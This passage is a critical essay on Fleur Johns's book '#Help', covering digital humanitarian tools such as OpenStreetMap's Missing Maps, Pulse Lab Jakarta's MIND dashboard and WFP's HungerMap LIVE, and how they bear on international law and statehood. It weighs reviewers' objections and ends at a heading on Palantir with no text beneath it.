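# Fleur Johns's "#Help: Digital Humanitarianism and the Remaking of International Order"

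## What the book studies: humanitarian work done through digital interfaces

*#Help: Digital Humanitarianism and the Remaking of International Order* (2023) is by Fleur Johns, a professor of international law at the University of Sydney. She studies the maps, dashboards, apps and other data tools that aid organisations and governments now use in humanitarian work, and how those tools change law and relations between states. She spent more than seven years on interviews and research into the work of humanitarian and development professionals in the United Nations system and elsewhere.

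Johns's central question is how the influx of digital technology into humanitarian practice alters the possibilities for "politico-legal life on the global plane", and what this suggests about the global order to come (p. 21, quoted in full in Fast, 2026, *Unfinished Critique and the Duality of Humanitarian Digital Technologies*). In other words, she asks what people, organisations and states can do to and for one another across borders once so much of the work is done on screens. She does not set out to evaluate the tools or recommend reforms.

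### From dams to data

Johns came to this subject through work with other legal scholars and political geographers on hydropower dams in the Mekong River basin in Southeast Asia. Tens of millions of people depend on the river, and a dam alters the flow of sediment and the migration of fish. In other countries, the people who stood to lose from these changes might have gone to court. In Thailand, Laos and Cambodia, and to a lesser extent in Vietnam, the law could do little for them. The conflict over who would lose a livelihood became, in practice, an argument about scientific and financial models, including how to model sediment and fish, as Johns recalls in Du and Johns's *Encounters in International Law* (2026).

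Johns told the media scholar Louis Ravn, in Ravn and Johns's *Digital Humanitarianism* (2024), that her interest in a class of algorithms modellers use to allow for uncertainty led to more than ten years of work on digital technology and its legal and political effects. She has no training in mathematics or computer science and says she wrote the book as a "non-expert collaborator". She and Wayne Wobcke, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), led the research project that paid for part of the work. UNSW's *Digital Humanitarianism* page names the project as "Data Science in Humanitarianism: Confronting Novel Law and Policy Challenges" and lists the Australian Government among its funders. Some of the team developed data science methods for humanitarian use, the kind of tool Johns was writing about, while others studied how such methods affect law and ethics.

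### Humanitarianism, and what makes it digital

Johns told Ravn that humanitarianism is a "register of governance", a way of governing in which people seek to relieve human suffering, and that it has a long and at times violent history. Wendy Wong's review of the book, *#Help* (2024), in the *American Journal of International Law*, quotes a different definition from page 4, which Johns takes from the Oxford English Dictionary. It defines humanitarianism as concern with human welfare as a pre-eminent good, and action that comes from this concern more than from strategy.

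If a company maps a flood zone mainly to improve its reputation, the work would not count as humanitarian under the dictionary definition. It could still count under Johns's spoken definition, which depends on how an activity governs people rather than on motives. Her definition suits her material better because the field she has in mind has expanded since the 1990s to include development assistance and disaster management, and many people now working in it have mixed motives.

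Johns uses "digital humanitarianism" as a catch-all term for recent changes in who does humanitarian work, and how, when and where they do it, to the extent that these changes are associated with digital technology, data science and machine learning.

The "who" has changed because technology companies have moved in, partly in search of goodwill, while international bodies, governments and charities have opened innovation units and hired data scientists to staff them. UN Global Pulse, an initiative to promote big data in development and humanitarian work, has run labs in Jakarta, Kampala and New York, according to the University of Cambridge's summary of a lecture Johns gave while she was writing the book. The "how" has changed because staff rely more on tools that analyse data and support decisions automatically, such as the World Food Programme's hunger dashboard, HungerMap LIVE. The "when"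 has shifted towards the present, as aid workers increasingly use real-time or near-real-time data. Wong gives the example of mobile phone records used in place of slower counts on the ground. The "where" now includes undersea cables, data centres and satellites, along with the offices of software firms and ministries of science. Johns did not want to tell a story about Silicon Valley alone, and much of the experimenting she describes happens in cities such as Jakarta and Bangkok.

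Johns calls digital humanitarianism "a very patchy phenomenon", which is certainly not under way everywhere or for everyone. It is hard to say how patchy it is. Zhonghua Du, the international lawyer who interviewed her for *Encounters in International Law*, recalls her saying in a podcast that she disagrees with much of the quantified work on the size of the field. Du thinks this is because the field is more plural than the criteria used to measure it. That may well be right, but without some measure of the field, readers have little basis for judging how typical the book's case studies are.

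### The interface

Johns studies interfaces, whereas social research on digital technology has often concentrated on algorithms and platforms. On page 9 she gives the word's common meaning, "a surface forming a boundary between distinct spaces or forms of matter", which frames an encounter or allows interaction across the boundary. Her own use also includes the interface's "effects and preconditions", as Fast notes, and she described interfaces to Ravn as combinations of hardware, software and human practice. An interface in this sense could include an online map, the machines and code behind it, and the habits of the people who read and edit it.

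OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers edit online, illustrates how an interface differs from a platform, an algorithm, an institution and legal doctrine. The platform is the service that hosts the map and its contributors. An algorithm is a set of coded instructions for turning inputs into outputs. For example, fAIr, one of the AI-assisted mapping tools that *Unbox Responsible GeoAI* (2026) mentions, uses one to propose building outlines from a satellite image. The institution is the charity that decides which district needs mapping. Doctrine is the body of settled legal rules and concepts, including any rule of international law about a state's control of its territory. The interface is the editing screen, with its image, menu of labels and save button, through which a person encounters all of these.

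Johns considers the other terms less useful for studying, in words Fast quotes from page 24, "how legal possibilities get shut down or opened up" and how power builds up in the process. She told Ravn that designers present interfaces as points of entry and try to make them feel smooth and useful, and that she wanted to take that smoothness apart. She also wanted readers to be able to do this with her. Much of what the public knows about digital technology in politics came from leaks and insider investigations, whereas anyone can open a public map or dashboard and examine it. Readers who do so may notice that they are already involved, as users, in the politics she describes. She told Du that she had not started from the algorithm because it seemed more promising to look at the data flows that algorithms learn from, where those flows go, and who is entitled to what.

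This openness is limited, because a visitor to a dashboard usually sees only the screen, not the agreements under which the data arrived or the code that sorted the data, although Johns's wide definition covers those too. An outsider can start a criticism from what the screen shows, but will probably need inside knowledge to complete it. Johns herself interviewed a significant number of data scientists and others for the book.

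### Infra-legal practices, and the analogue and the digital

Johns calls objects such as editing screens "infra-legal" because they lie below or beside what legal scholars usually study but still have legal effects. She adapts the word from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote of "infra-law" as an extension of law's general forms. On her account, legal norms move out of the courts and treaties where lawyers expect to find them, take other forms, and often move back. The Mekong models are a clear example. Another, which she gave Du, is the data scientist who builds a tool to help govern the response to a famine. Johns aims to show that such people are in a sense doing international law, even though they do not think of their work that way.

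I would be easy to stretch this too far.

The claim is convincing where a tool determines something that law would otherwise determine, such as who qualifies for aid. It is weaker where officials only consult the tool. The term "infra-legal" covers both situations.

Johns uses the contrast between analogue and digital throughout the book. An analogue device represents a thing by varying continuously with it, as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature, while a digital device uses discrete units, like a display that jumps from 20 to 21. Johns takes the contrast from Anthony Wilden's work of the early 1970s and from later writers, including N. Katherine Hayles and Alexander Galloway, and applies it to law and government as well as machines. She stresses that the difference is material, since engineers build the two kinds of machine differently. Most of what she studies mixes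 the two, and she thinks the tension between them never fully resolves.

Johns told Du that much in legal work and human relations falls outside the contrast. She uses it partly to avoid two predictions she distrusts: that digital technology must bring ever more inequality and monopoly, and that it will make people freer and more capable.

### The Missing Maps Project

Johns develops these ideas in her chapter on maps. After the Haiti earthquake of January 2010, OpenStreetMap volunteers built a map of the country that became a valuable source of information for relief efforts, according to *What "Crowdsourcing" Obscures* (2012). The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), a US-registered non-profit, organises mapping of this kind and runs the Missing Maps Project jointly with the American Red Cross, the British Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières.

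The "missing" places are disaster-prone areas, mostly in poor countries, where existing maps show few roads or houses. HOT divides each area into small tasks and lists them online. A volunteer anywhere in the world picks a task and traces the buildings and roads on a satellite image, and a more experienced mapper checks the result. People who live in the area add details that satellites can't show, such as street names or which building is a clinic. According to HeiGIT's *Missing Maps* page, aid organisations then use the map to coordinate relief supplies, find vulnerable areas and prepare for the next crisis. HeiGIT, a research institute in Heidelberg, has supported the project since 2015, so it is not a neutral judge of the project's benefits.

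The work is repetitive and takes little training. In *Reliable, Routable, and Reproducible* (2024), a study of pedestrian paths rather than disasters, five undergraduate interns used HOT's software. After two hours of training, each intern had a week to finish 150 tasks, each about the size of a street intersection. After each task, the intern recorded whether it was complete and whether the image had been good enough to judge by.

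Johns compares the project with much older maps. In the 1790s the physician Valentine Seaman plotted cases of yellow fever in New York, and about a century later Charles Booth coloured the streets of London by the poverty or comfort of the households in them. Her lecture also covered maps of flooding in Bangladesh and the food insecurity mapping of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Each of these maps marks a danger or a need on a plan of a place so that others can act on it. According to Wong, Johns also finds that old and new maps alike take no account of the social and political circumstances of the places they cover. Seaman's map, for example, does not show why particular people lived where the fever was. The older maps are also not neatly analogue, since Seaman had already turned the sick into separate points.

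Digital mapping adds constant updating and many more layers of data. It also changes authorship, because Seaman and Booth were responsible for their own maps, while a crowd-sourced map combines the work of volunteers of differing skill. Johns writes that the analysis of digital data is "generally indifferent as to its source" (p. 65). Wong infers that digital maps distort more than earlier ones.

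That does not follow in every respect. OpenStreetMap keeps a public history of who changed what and when, which is more than Booth's readers had, and HeiGIT uses contribution data to track the work. Johns's remark best fits people who build on a finished layer without checking its history. The evidence supports her on coverage. *Unbox Responsible GeoAI* describes a severe bias in OpenStreetMap towards the Global North, and warns that a large volume of mapping after a disaster does not in itself make the data more representative. Missing Maps exists to fill such gaps, but adding a great many buildings can still leave underrepresented places unmapped.

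Her other criticisms, again according to Wong's account of the chapter, concern labour. Crowd-sourcing can put the onus on vulnerable people to document their own conditions, while making mapmaking cheaper (p. 59). Johns similarly told Ravn that training for digital tools often encourages communities to think they should report regularly on their condition and needs. In Missing Maps, this criticism applies to the local stage of the work. People far from any danger do most of the tracing, and they risk mistaking mapmaking for humanitarian work when it is a means by which humanitarians do their work. Tracing roofs helps only if aid workers later use the map, as they did in Haiti. The number of tasks volunteers have finished, which HOT's software can show, is therefore not a measure of how many people they have helped.

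An open map does not guarantee a fair result for the people on it, either (pp. 61–62). According to the Cambridge summary, Johns also asks how this kind of mapping prepares a space for intervention and how it affects the jurisdiction of those who act there. When charities and their volunteers decide which settlements appear on the map that relief agencies use, they take on part of a job that states' survey offices have long done.

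### Wong's objection: brokers and assemblages

Wong accepts that relationships made through technology deserve this attention, but doubts that "interface" is the right concept for them. The concept comes from computing and engineering, which do not study societies. She thinks existing theories, including network theory, on which she has worked, already cover much of the same subject.

Network theorists take relationships, not individual members, as their unit of analysis. A broker is a member who connects groups that would otherwise have little contact. Researchers measure brokerage by "betweenness centrality", which reflects how often a member lies on the shortest path between two others. Ideas and practices can spread through a few such members, and Wong suggests that UN agencies and Médecins Sans Frontières helped digital tools spread this way. She adds "network effects", the advantages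 that draw members to a network and keep them there. Assemblage theory, which she traces to Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, treats action as something that people and things produce together. According to Wong, Johns uses the word "assemblage" in a few places without discussing the theory, and Johns's long review of other literatures omits research on social networks.

The idea of brokers helps explain Missing Maps. Médecins Sans Frontières and the two Red Cross societies had staff in the field and a public at home, so they were well placed to bring volunteers and relief workers together. A researcher who wants to know why the practice caught on should probably start there. But a diagram of who is connected to whom leaves out the interface, including which labels a volunteer can give a building, whose edits survive checking, and what an aid worker sees at the end. Two brokers might use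 the same editing screen, and one broker might replace its screen with another and change what residents can report. Johns's question about which possibilities open and close is largely about these features of the interface, so it can't be answered by studying brokers alone.

Assemblage theory is harder to set aside. Johns describes an interface as a combination of hardware, software and human practice, which is very nearly a description of an assemblage. In an interview with Ravn in April 2024, about three months after Wong's review appeared, she defended her choice of interfaces over algorithms and platforms but did not address either of Wong's alternatives. Her reasons are mostly about where to begin. A reader can open a dashboard and start asking questions about it, while an assemblage has no obvious boundary or starting point. That is a good reason to use interfaces as a method, but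 it does not show that "interface" explains anything "assemblage" could not, so Wong's complaint stands on that point.

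## Populations and emergencies on United Nations dashboards

Aid organisations have long relied on censuses and surveys to find out how many people a disaster has affected, where they are and what they lack. In her chapter on populations, Johns argues that digital tools describe something different from the population that a census or survey describes. In the next chapter, she asks how constantly updated data affects the way people understand and respond to emergencies.

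### From samples to proxies

To find out how many households in a province are going hungry, a statistician would normally interview a random sample of them. Random selection lets her work out how far the result is likely to be from the truth. With a simple random sample of 1,000 households, the share who report skipping a meal will be within about three percentage points of the share in the whole province 95 times out of 100.

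Data scientists in aid work often use records that people leave behind when they make a phone call, search the web or post a message. These records are proxies for what the aid worker wants to know. They arrive quickly and cost little, but they aren't drawn at random, so even millions of them don't provide the margin of error that a random sample would. In Wong's account of the chapter, such data is more about what people did than about the people themselves, and Johns thinks it misses the "thickness" of populations (p. 82).

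A project in Indonesia shows how a proxy works. Pulse Lab Jakarta's *Project Repository* describes an attempt to estimate the daily prices of beef, chicken, onion and chilli from Twitter. The lab's researchers collected 41,761 relevant tweets from June 2012 to September 2013. Their model started from the previous day's estimate, gave tweeted prices more weight when more people posted them, and limited how far a price could move in a day. The estimates followed official prices closely.

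This is weaker evidence for proxies than it seems. The researchers took the daily limit from the history of official prices and also considered how far tweeted prices differed from the last official price. Official figures therefore helped produce the estimates that the team then compared with official figures. The lab also chose Indonesia partly because the government already published reliable prices every day or week. The method would be most useful in a country without such figures, but nobody there could set the limit or check the result.

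Johns calls the groupings this kind of work produces "digital aggregates". In Ravn and Johns, she describes them as composites that are often much more fleeting than a population and are at least partly assembled by automated processes. An example would be all the phones that moved away from a volcano in the past day. Their owners don't know they belong to a group, and the group will be different tomorrow. To turn phones into a number of people, an analyst has to know how many residents each phone represents. When Pulse Lab Jakarta prepared for cyclones in Samoa, it compared phone subscriber density with population density to get rough scaling factors, so even this aggregate depended on an ordinary population count.

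### MIND, layer by layer

Johns's main case in the chapter is MIND (Managing Information in Natural Disasters), an online tool that combines data from many sources after a disaster. Pulse Lab Jakarta built it. The lab, a joint facility of the UN and the Indonesian government, opened in 2012 as part of UN Global Pulse and had Australian support, according to its *Annual Report 2019* (2023). Johns's project and the lab published a blog post together in March 2019, according to UNSW's *Publications* page.

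United Nations in Indonesia's *Managing Relevant Information in the Aftermath of Natural Disasters* (2019) announced the launch that May and called the tool a "research prototype". UN Global Pulse explains that responders lose time after an earthquake or eruption because each holds a different piece of the information, and that the tool was meant to solve this problem. UN Global Pulse names the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), government disaster authorities and affected communities as users.

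Users of MIND see the data in layers. GovInsider's *How Indonesia plans to use data for disaster response*, a reprint of the lab's own description, describes the layers of an early version called DisasterMon, using the 2018 earthquake in Palu, on the island of Sulawesi, as an example.

The logistics layer uses OpenStreetMap to plan routes. It showed that the drive from Kasiguncu Airport to a school near the earthquake site might take five hours, on a road that climbs above 900 metres. Drivers can also use it to choose a vehicle and estimate how much fuel they need, according to GIScience Blog's *Disaster monitoring with Openrouteservice, example from UN Pulse Lab Jarkarta*. The routes depend on the map's accuracy, so if a landslide has blocked the road, the estimate will be wrong until somebody edits the map.

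The socio-economic layer gives a region's population, income per head and poverty rate, so that authorities can estimate what supplies the region needs. The lab took these conventional statistics from the World Bank. In the Palu example, the data ended in 2017, the year before the earthquake. Regional averages also can't show which neighbourhoods are poor.

For the social media layer, software collected reports of deaths, injuries, evacuations and shelters from verified Twitter accounts. It also counted tweets about the earthquake and picked out common words and widely shared videos. MIND added casualty figures from written reports and used Google search trends to gauge public feeling. Wong objects that only certain people tweet, and that news websites can spread falsehoods while a story is developing. Using verified accounts probably kept out many rumours, but it also excluded most residents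 of Palu.

Registered users could add their own data in a custom layer. The lab used this layer to shade parts of Sulawesi according to how many relief agencies were working there, with darker green for more agencies. An area could be pale because it needed little help, or because it needed a great deal and was getting none.

A user who clicks through MIND's layers faces a transport problem, then a poverty problem, then a stream of news, then a coordination problem. Johns writes that the problem MIND presents to its users is "constantly shifting", and that the tool divides the world by "the passing interests of the time-poor and the information-overloaded" (pp. 87–88, quoted in Fast). Fast adds that merging the sources tends to obscure the people affected and what they need.

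A relief coordinator does have all of these problems, and may be glad to switch between them. The criticism is stronger when it concerns what all the layers leave out. A user could look at every layer without learning why poor families lived on dangerous ground, or on what terms companies collected and shared the data they hold. Johns herself makes the point about terms (p. 78).

It is unclear whether MIND still runs. According to Pulse Lab Jakarta's *Annual Report 2022* (2023), the lab's programme was due to end in June 2023, when the lab would become a regional office called UN Global Pulse Asia Pacific. UN Global Pulse says on its page about MIND that the tool has proved useful, but names no disaster in which responders used it. The lab's list of ways it had changed its partners' operations in 2019 includes a study of women's safety on night buses, a map of financial services and an inflation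 dashboard, but not MIND, which was then only months old.

UN Global Pulse has since promoted another programme, DISHA (Data Insights for Social and Humanitarian Action), which its *Annual Narrative Report 2024* (2025) credits with helping organisations identify up to six times faster where to deliver food, shelter and medical care. Without comparable evidence for MIND, Johns's reading of it tells us more about how its builders wanted people to see a disaster than about how responders used it.

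### Biopolitics and sensopolitics

Foucault used the word "biopolitics" for government that manages the life, health and death of populations, and he summed it up as "make live and let die". Modern states count births and deaths, vaccinate children and build sewers, but they can also let people die by leaving them out of these efforts.

Johns adds her own formula, "make perceive and let pass", and calls this way of governing "sensopolitics". Those who govern this way get people to notice things and encourage them to let those things pass without much further thought.

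Johns moves from biopolitics to sensopolitics through the idea of the digital aggregate. Biopolitics requires a population, a lasting group whose death rate an official can measure and try to lower. A person using MIND sees an aggregate, which may change at the next update. She can't feed or vaccinate it, but she can filter it, add data to it, or look at another layer. In Ravn and Johns, Johns compares this to working on a "mezzanine", a floor between those who govern and the population below. People on the mezzanine still talk about saving lives, but they directly manage data. The tool's most immediate effect is on what its users notice and for how long.

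In the graph of tweets about the Palu earthquake, for example, a rising line shows that something terrible has happened. When the line falls a few days later, people may have stopped posting without having found shelter. A user who treats the graph as a measure of need will conclude too early that the disaster is over.

Johns does not think sensopolitics has replaced biopolitics. She told Ravn that Foucault's analysis remains very powerful, and that Foucault himself studied how techniques of government change. But she argues that some new techniques are hard to understand if scholars describe them only in his terms.

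### How much one tool can show

Wong calls this chapter perhaps the most insightful in the book, and also the most overstated. She complains, among other things, that Johns never really defines sensopolitics. Johns's explanation of the term to Ravn a few months later largely meets that complaint, and Johns said she was repeating the book's description. But the definition is very broad, and also fits newspaper editors, who bring things to people's attention and let them turn the page. To show that anyone governs in this way, Johns would need a case in which, for example, an agency sent less aid to a district because the district no longer appeared on the screen.

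Wong also points out that the chapter relies largely on MIND. The existence of one tool doesn't show that humanitarians have given up working on the ground, and she concludes that data may be "ascendant" without being dominant. The lab's record supports her. After the Palu earthquake it also helped the Red Cross and UN agencies produce *Suara Komunitas* ("Community Voices"), a bulletin that drew on discussions with survivors, focus groups and radio programmes. In its 2019 report the lab, which built MIND, wrote that it needed "thick data" from people's stories to answer questions it could not answer with big data. This is very close to Johns's point about thickness.

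In Du and Johns, Johns explained that she uses a case as a "point of re-entry" into a very large question, which the case need not settle, rather than to test a hypothesis. She trained as a common lawyer, and common lawyers reason from a case's details towards a principle, or towards the explanation that would make best sense of the case. They don't usually ask whether it is representative. She calls her approach "non-positivist empiricism" and describes it as "a making, not a recording".

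This is a good defence of part of her argument. One well-chosen tool is enough to show that a technique exists and that "biopolitics" describes it poorly, but it can't show how common the technique is. Yet Johns also told Ravn that "prevailing governance practices" that use digital technology "often" operate at a level detached from the population. A point of re-entry can't support that claim about frequency, and common lawyers would also look for more decisions before calling a practice prevailing.

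Wong's remaining objection is that data is less detached from people than Johns suggests. Analysts use it to sort people into new groups, often without their knowledge, and the sorting has consequences for those people. For example, according to the council that took over the lab's map of financial services, Indonesia's social affairs ministry used it to help pay out cash transfers, so a poor family's access to money could depend partly on what the map showed. Johns accepts that aggregates are related to populations, but her image of a separate floor makes that relationship easy to forget.

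### Hunger and drought in near-real time

The main case in the chapter on emergencies is HungerMap LIVE, a website run by the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency. The site is meant to help assess, monitor and predict hunger in more than 90 countries in close to real time, according to WFP's *Hunger Map LIVE* (2021). It combines data from many sources, updates the data daily and displays it on a map.

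Some of the figures come from interviews in which WFP asks households what they have eaten and how they are coping. From the answers, it estimates the share of people who are not eating enough and the share who have resorted to severe measures to get food. Where WFP has no recent interviews, a machine learning model estimates the same shares from other information, such as rainfall, food prices and conflict. These estimates of present conditions are called "nowcasts". The model is trained on data from places where interviewers collected answers, so nowcasts depend on surveys too. Two countries can have the same colour on the map even if interviewers reached households in only one of them.

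VAMPIRE (Vulnerability Analysis Monitoring Platform for Impact of Regional Events) has a narrower scope. WFP and Pulse Lab Jakarta developed it to track how drought and flood affect food supplies in Indonesia. It finds the areas most at risk by combining weather data with surveys of food and living conditions, as data.europa.eu's *Pulse Lab Jakarta* also describes. Officials can compare a drought's extent with its effects on markets and with how people are coping, according to Pulse Lab Jakarta's *Review of Annual Activities, Progress, Lessons Learnt as an Innovation Driver*. In 2018 the developers added a count of days since the last rain and a flood forecast, which users can compare with maps of crops and population. Sri Lanka's disaster ministry adapted the platform, which won WFP's innovation prize for 2017, Pulse Lab Jakarta (2019) reported.

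Johns had already examined HungerMap LIVE with colleagues from her research project in *Nowcasting for hunger relief* (Wobcke, Compton and colleagues, 2023). They asked what people in development expect the site to do and how well it is set up to do it. They combined computer science and statistics with social analysis, and read the site closely, as a literary scholar reads a text.

The second question is more practical than those Johns asks in #Help. A close reading of a website can show what users are able to learn from it, but finding out whether hungry people got food sooner would take a record of the decisions officials made after looking at the site. The study also covered the version of the site online at the time, and WFP has since piloted forecasts for 30, 60 and 90 days ahead in five countries.

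### Palliative presentism

According to Wong, Johns argues that more data about emergencies often leads to paralysis instead of faster help, because organisations put their effort into improving the data when they could be improving conditions on the ground. Responsibility also becomes less clear because, as Fast puts the argument, everyone can see the data, so everyone is responsible and in effect no one is.

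WFP's description of HungerMap LIVE gives this argument some support. The first two aims it lists for continuous monitoring are to make people aware of the situation in good time and to trigger further analysis or surveys. Both aims lead to more knowledge, with no mention of food. Still, checking a rough estimate before sending a convoy is sensible, and a survey that confirms a famine may persuade donors to pay for the convoy.

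Pulse Lab Jakarta's work in Vanuatu suggests that data is more likely to help when an authority with the power to act has asked for it. When the Ambae volcano erupted again in August 2018, the government asked the lab where people had gone, and the lab used mobile phone records to answer. A public dashboard gives everyone the same information without making anyone responsible for acting on it. The lab does not say what the government did with the answer, so the case is evidence that responsibility was clearer, but it does not show whether relief improved.

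Johns's argument is also about time. She told Ravn that digital tools tend towards "amplifying, enlarging, and data-enriching the present". In the title of a 2025 article in the *European Journal of International Law*, she called this problem "palliative presentism". Palliative care eases a patient's symptoms without curing the disease. Palliative presentism is, broadly, emergency work that becomes absorbed in watching and easing a constantly updated present. An agency might send food to a district each time it turns red on the map but never deal with the debts or land seizures that keep its people poor.

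In a 2011 study of tweets from Indonesia and the United States, researchers found that Twitter was a promising guide to people's immediate worries about food, fuel and housing, but a poor guide to their long-term aspirations. An agency that learns about people mainly from their posts will therefore know more about their immediate worries than about the lives they hope to lead.

Two objections limit the argument. First, flood forecasts and 90-day hunger forecasts look ahead, and Johns acknowledges that the tools are still "future-facing in various ways". Second, Wong questions the contrast Johns draws between a digital focus on the present and humanitarians' concern with the future (pp. 114–15). She suspects that Johns has in mind the long-term work of development organisations such as Oxfam. Emergency workers have always had to deal with the present, and a surgeon in a field hospital does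 not fail at her job by leaving land reform to others. Johns's criticism is fairer when applied to organisations that claim to do both kinds of work, or to crises that have lasted decades.

Johns still wants people to pay attention to the present. Writing about how international lawyers treat time, she resists the urge to search the present for traces of history or hurry on to the future, and draws attention to scholarship that gives the present more weight, which she calls "neo-presentist". For someone looking at a hunger map, this could mean considering today's figure long enough to ask who chose what to measure, who could act on it now, and what they owe to the people counted in it.

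## States, companies and contracts: how international order is said to change

A hunger map changes what aid workers see. In her subtitle, Johns makes a much larger claim, that digital humanitarianism is remaking international order.

Johns argues, roughly, that digital tools can change what it takes to be a state in practice, and who has power over states, without anyone amending a treaty. In her account, international law treats states as its basic units and has a standard description of what a state is. Governments and aid organisations now use digital tools for much of the work behind each part of that description. These tools group people, divide up land and connect governments differently from earlier censuses, paper maps and diplomats, and many of the tools belong to companies. Johns writes that international order is "already otherwise than it has been" (p. 28).

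### The Montevideo criteria

The standard description of a state comes from Article 1 of the Montevideo Convention, which governments from the Americas signed in December 1933. It lists four criteria: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

Johns built her Annual Kirby Lecture, given online on 30 June 2021, around this article (ANU, *The Annual Kirby Lecture in International Law*, 2021). Montevideo is also home to DLocal, a payments company then valued at US$5 billion, which lets firms such as Amazon and Uber trade in local currencies in 29 countries. The published lecture, *International Law and the Provocations of the Digital* (Johns 2022), treats the company as a sign that international law is being "reformatted" a second time. Johns later rewrote the lecture as the book's chapter on states, for readers who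 may never have heard of the Convention.

Johns told Ravn that she chose the criteria because international lawyers would recognise them at once and could use them to follow what is changing. Her claim is about how governments keep a state going from day to day, so a lawyer could not refute it by pointing out that the legal test is the same as in 1933.

For population, Johns relies on the digital aggregates from her earlier chapter. A count of the phones that have moved since yesterday is very different from a permanent population. But a country still has its residents no matter how an aid agency counts them, so the change is in how officials govern them.

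### Phone data across a border

Johns says that digital mapping gives territory a "pixelated, associative quality". Officials can apply a rule briefly to a small patch of land, where they might once have applied it to a whole province or country. She was already developing this idea in a 2017 talk, reported in Loefflad's *Fleur Johns* (2017), where she argued that new ways of gathering and analysing data should make lawyers rethink territory, which they usually assume to be fixed.

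Johns's example is the use of mobile phone data to follow people across borders after a disaster. Suppose a flood hits a valley that spans two countries. Each phone connects to a nearby tower, and the phone company records which tower and when. An analyst treats the tower a phone used at night before the flood as its home, compares it with the tower the phone used afterwards, and counts the moves between each pair of areas. The analyst can then map these moves as arrows without marking the border.

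The border matters a great deal in law. A family that walks two miles and stays in its own country keeps its claims on its own government, while a family that walks the same distance across the border may need permission to stay. A map of phone locations may show both families as part of the same cluster.

Johns thinks such maps can correct officials' assumptions. People may find support in places that others consider insecure, even without legal status there, and may struggle in places that are supposed to be safe. The maps can also change which area an agency assigns people to when it decides who is entitled to help. She says similar data used by economists suggests that itinerant workers matter more to some economies than people had thought.

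Johns calls phone data "relatively indifferent" to legal jurisdictions, which is only partly right. Governments license phone companies country by country, and a phone that crosses a border usually switches to another company's network, or its owner buys a new SIM card. Unless the companies on both sides share their records, the phone can't be tracked across the border. In the Vanuatu case, a government asked for phone records to find out where its own people had gone, so the data helped it keep track of its own territory. Johns accepts that, in some ways, states are guarding their borders more intensely than ever. Phone data can make a border matter less for some purposes, but whether it does depends partly on agreements between companies that operate under national law.

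### Are digital states more isolated?

In discussing relations between states, Johns points to automated flows of data, including shared intelligence and data about humanitarian work. According to Wong, the chapter's main point is that states under analogue conditions had to deal with one another and with their own populations to establish their statehood, whereas data lets them govern in greater isolation. A government can use satellites and data from the ground, so it relies less on its neighbours.

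Wong calls this a stretch because data is always relational. Nobody can tell whether 40 millimetres of rain means a drought without comparing it with other years or places. This is true, but it doesn't quite answer the claim, because a ministry can compare its rainfall with that of every country in the region without speaking to any of their governments.

Johns's own material gives a better reason for doubt. Governments that automatically share intelligence are more closely tied than before. According to Wong's summary, the chapter also shows states working alone, with other states (often through the UN), and with charities and other organisations. Sri Lanka adapted its drought platform from the one WFP had helped develop for Indonesia.

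The claim about isolation depends on associating the digital with separation and the analogue with relationships. In 2026 Johns told Du that she doesn't want readers to treat the contrast between analogue and digital as "a key that unlocks everything". If the contrast doesn't explain everything, she could drop the claim about isolation without much damage to her argument. Her more important point is that a government's dealings with others depend on who supplies its data, whether or not it is isolated.

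### The standard of datafication

Johns describes governments that hand more of their work to technology contractors while also trying to build their own skills. She argues that a new measure of competent government, which she calls the "standard of datafication", is emerging from this.

The name echoes the "standard of civilisation", which European lawyers and diplomats used in the colonial period to decide which peoples qualified for statehood. Those they judged uncivilised could lose their territory or have unequal treaties forced on them. Johns told Du that the Montevideo Convention was partly an effort, led by Latin American states, to challenge this racist thinking. Its four criteria for statehood include having a government, but none is a test of civilisation. If states now have to prove themselves through their data, they again face a test of quality.

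Johns's argument begins with the claim that governments are expected to show they are competent by amassing and using digital data. There is good evidence that governments are building systems to do so, such as Indonesia's joint lab with the UN. It is less clear that anyone holds them to this standard. A ministry may want a flood dashboard to protect people from floods rather than to prove its competence. Stronger evidence of the expectation would be a lender or donor that refused money to a government because its data was poor.

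Johns then argues that a state that seems to have too little data on its land or people can be accused of incompetence. This is plausible. HungerMap LIVE can show a model's estimate for a country without recent interviews, and that country's officials may have no figures of their own to dispute it with.

The last step concerns armed force. Under a disputed legal doctrine, a state under attack from an armed group based abroad may strike the group there without the host government's consent if that government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. The United States used this argument when it bombed Islamic State in Syria in 2014. Johns cites work on the doctrine by the international lawyer Ntina Tzouvala, and warns that a state with too little data could also be accused of being unwilling or unable, and then attacked.

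The colonial standard and the doctrine are both documented, but Johns presents the connection between them through data as a warning. She told Ravn that such states are "vulnerable to allegations" and "potentially" exposed to violence, but gave no example of an attack justified this way. The doctrine is also narrower than her argument needs. It concerns a government's ability to stop a particular threat, and a government can lack hunger statistics and still police its border. In 2014 the United States complained that Syria had failed to confront the group, not that Syria's data was poor.

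Dependence on companies is a more immediate danger. Johns told Du that a government that has to ask a company for data on its own territory and people becomes a customer, and has to deal on those terms to keep its capacity to govern. Du adds that the lecture describes "data doubles", digital pictures of a country's politics and economy that companies create alongside, and sometimes in place of, the government's own.

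### Why companies take part

Ravn and Johns give several reasons for technology companies to enter aid work. It helps them answer public hostility and put off regulation. It brings in new users, whose activity produces more data. It also helps companies keep their employees by reassuring them that their work does some good. Finally, a crisis is a good place to try things out because rules are looser, everyone is in a hurry, and people who urgently need help are in a poor position to ask who else benefits.

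These are inferences from what companies stand to gain, and Johns introduced the first with "I guess". A report by the digital rights group Access Now, described by ICTworks (2024), supports the last. It found that aid partnerships with technology firms seem to escape data-protection rules. The partners may claim that the rules do not apply to the technology or the place, keep their agreements secret, or rely on legal immunities.

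Fast describes similar findings in two other books. Mirca Madianou writes of "surreptitious experimentation", in which systems running in the background of an aid operation are used to test things on people without their consent. Kristin Bergtora Sandvik follows Khushi Baby, an infant's necklace with a chip in it, from a course on technology for global problems to a platform that collects biometric data from babies, mothers and health workers.

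Johns's own example is Project Lucy, IBM's programme to apply its Watson artificial intelligence system to problems in Africa. She told Du that it shows how humanitarian work can be a testing ground for things that a company later turns into commercial assets. The project illustrates her concern but is not yet evidence for it, because she doesn't name anything in the dialogue that IBM tried out in Africa and then sold elsewhere. The dialogue's only reference for the project is a 2024 blog post by an Italian company, VueTel Italia.

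### Palantir and the food basket

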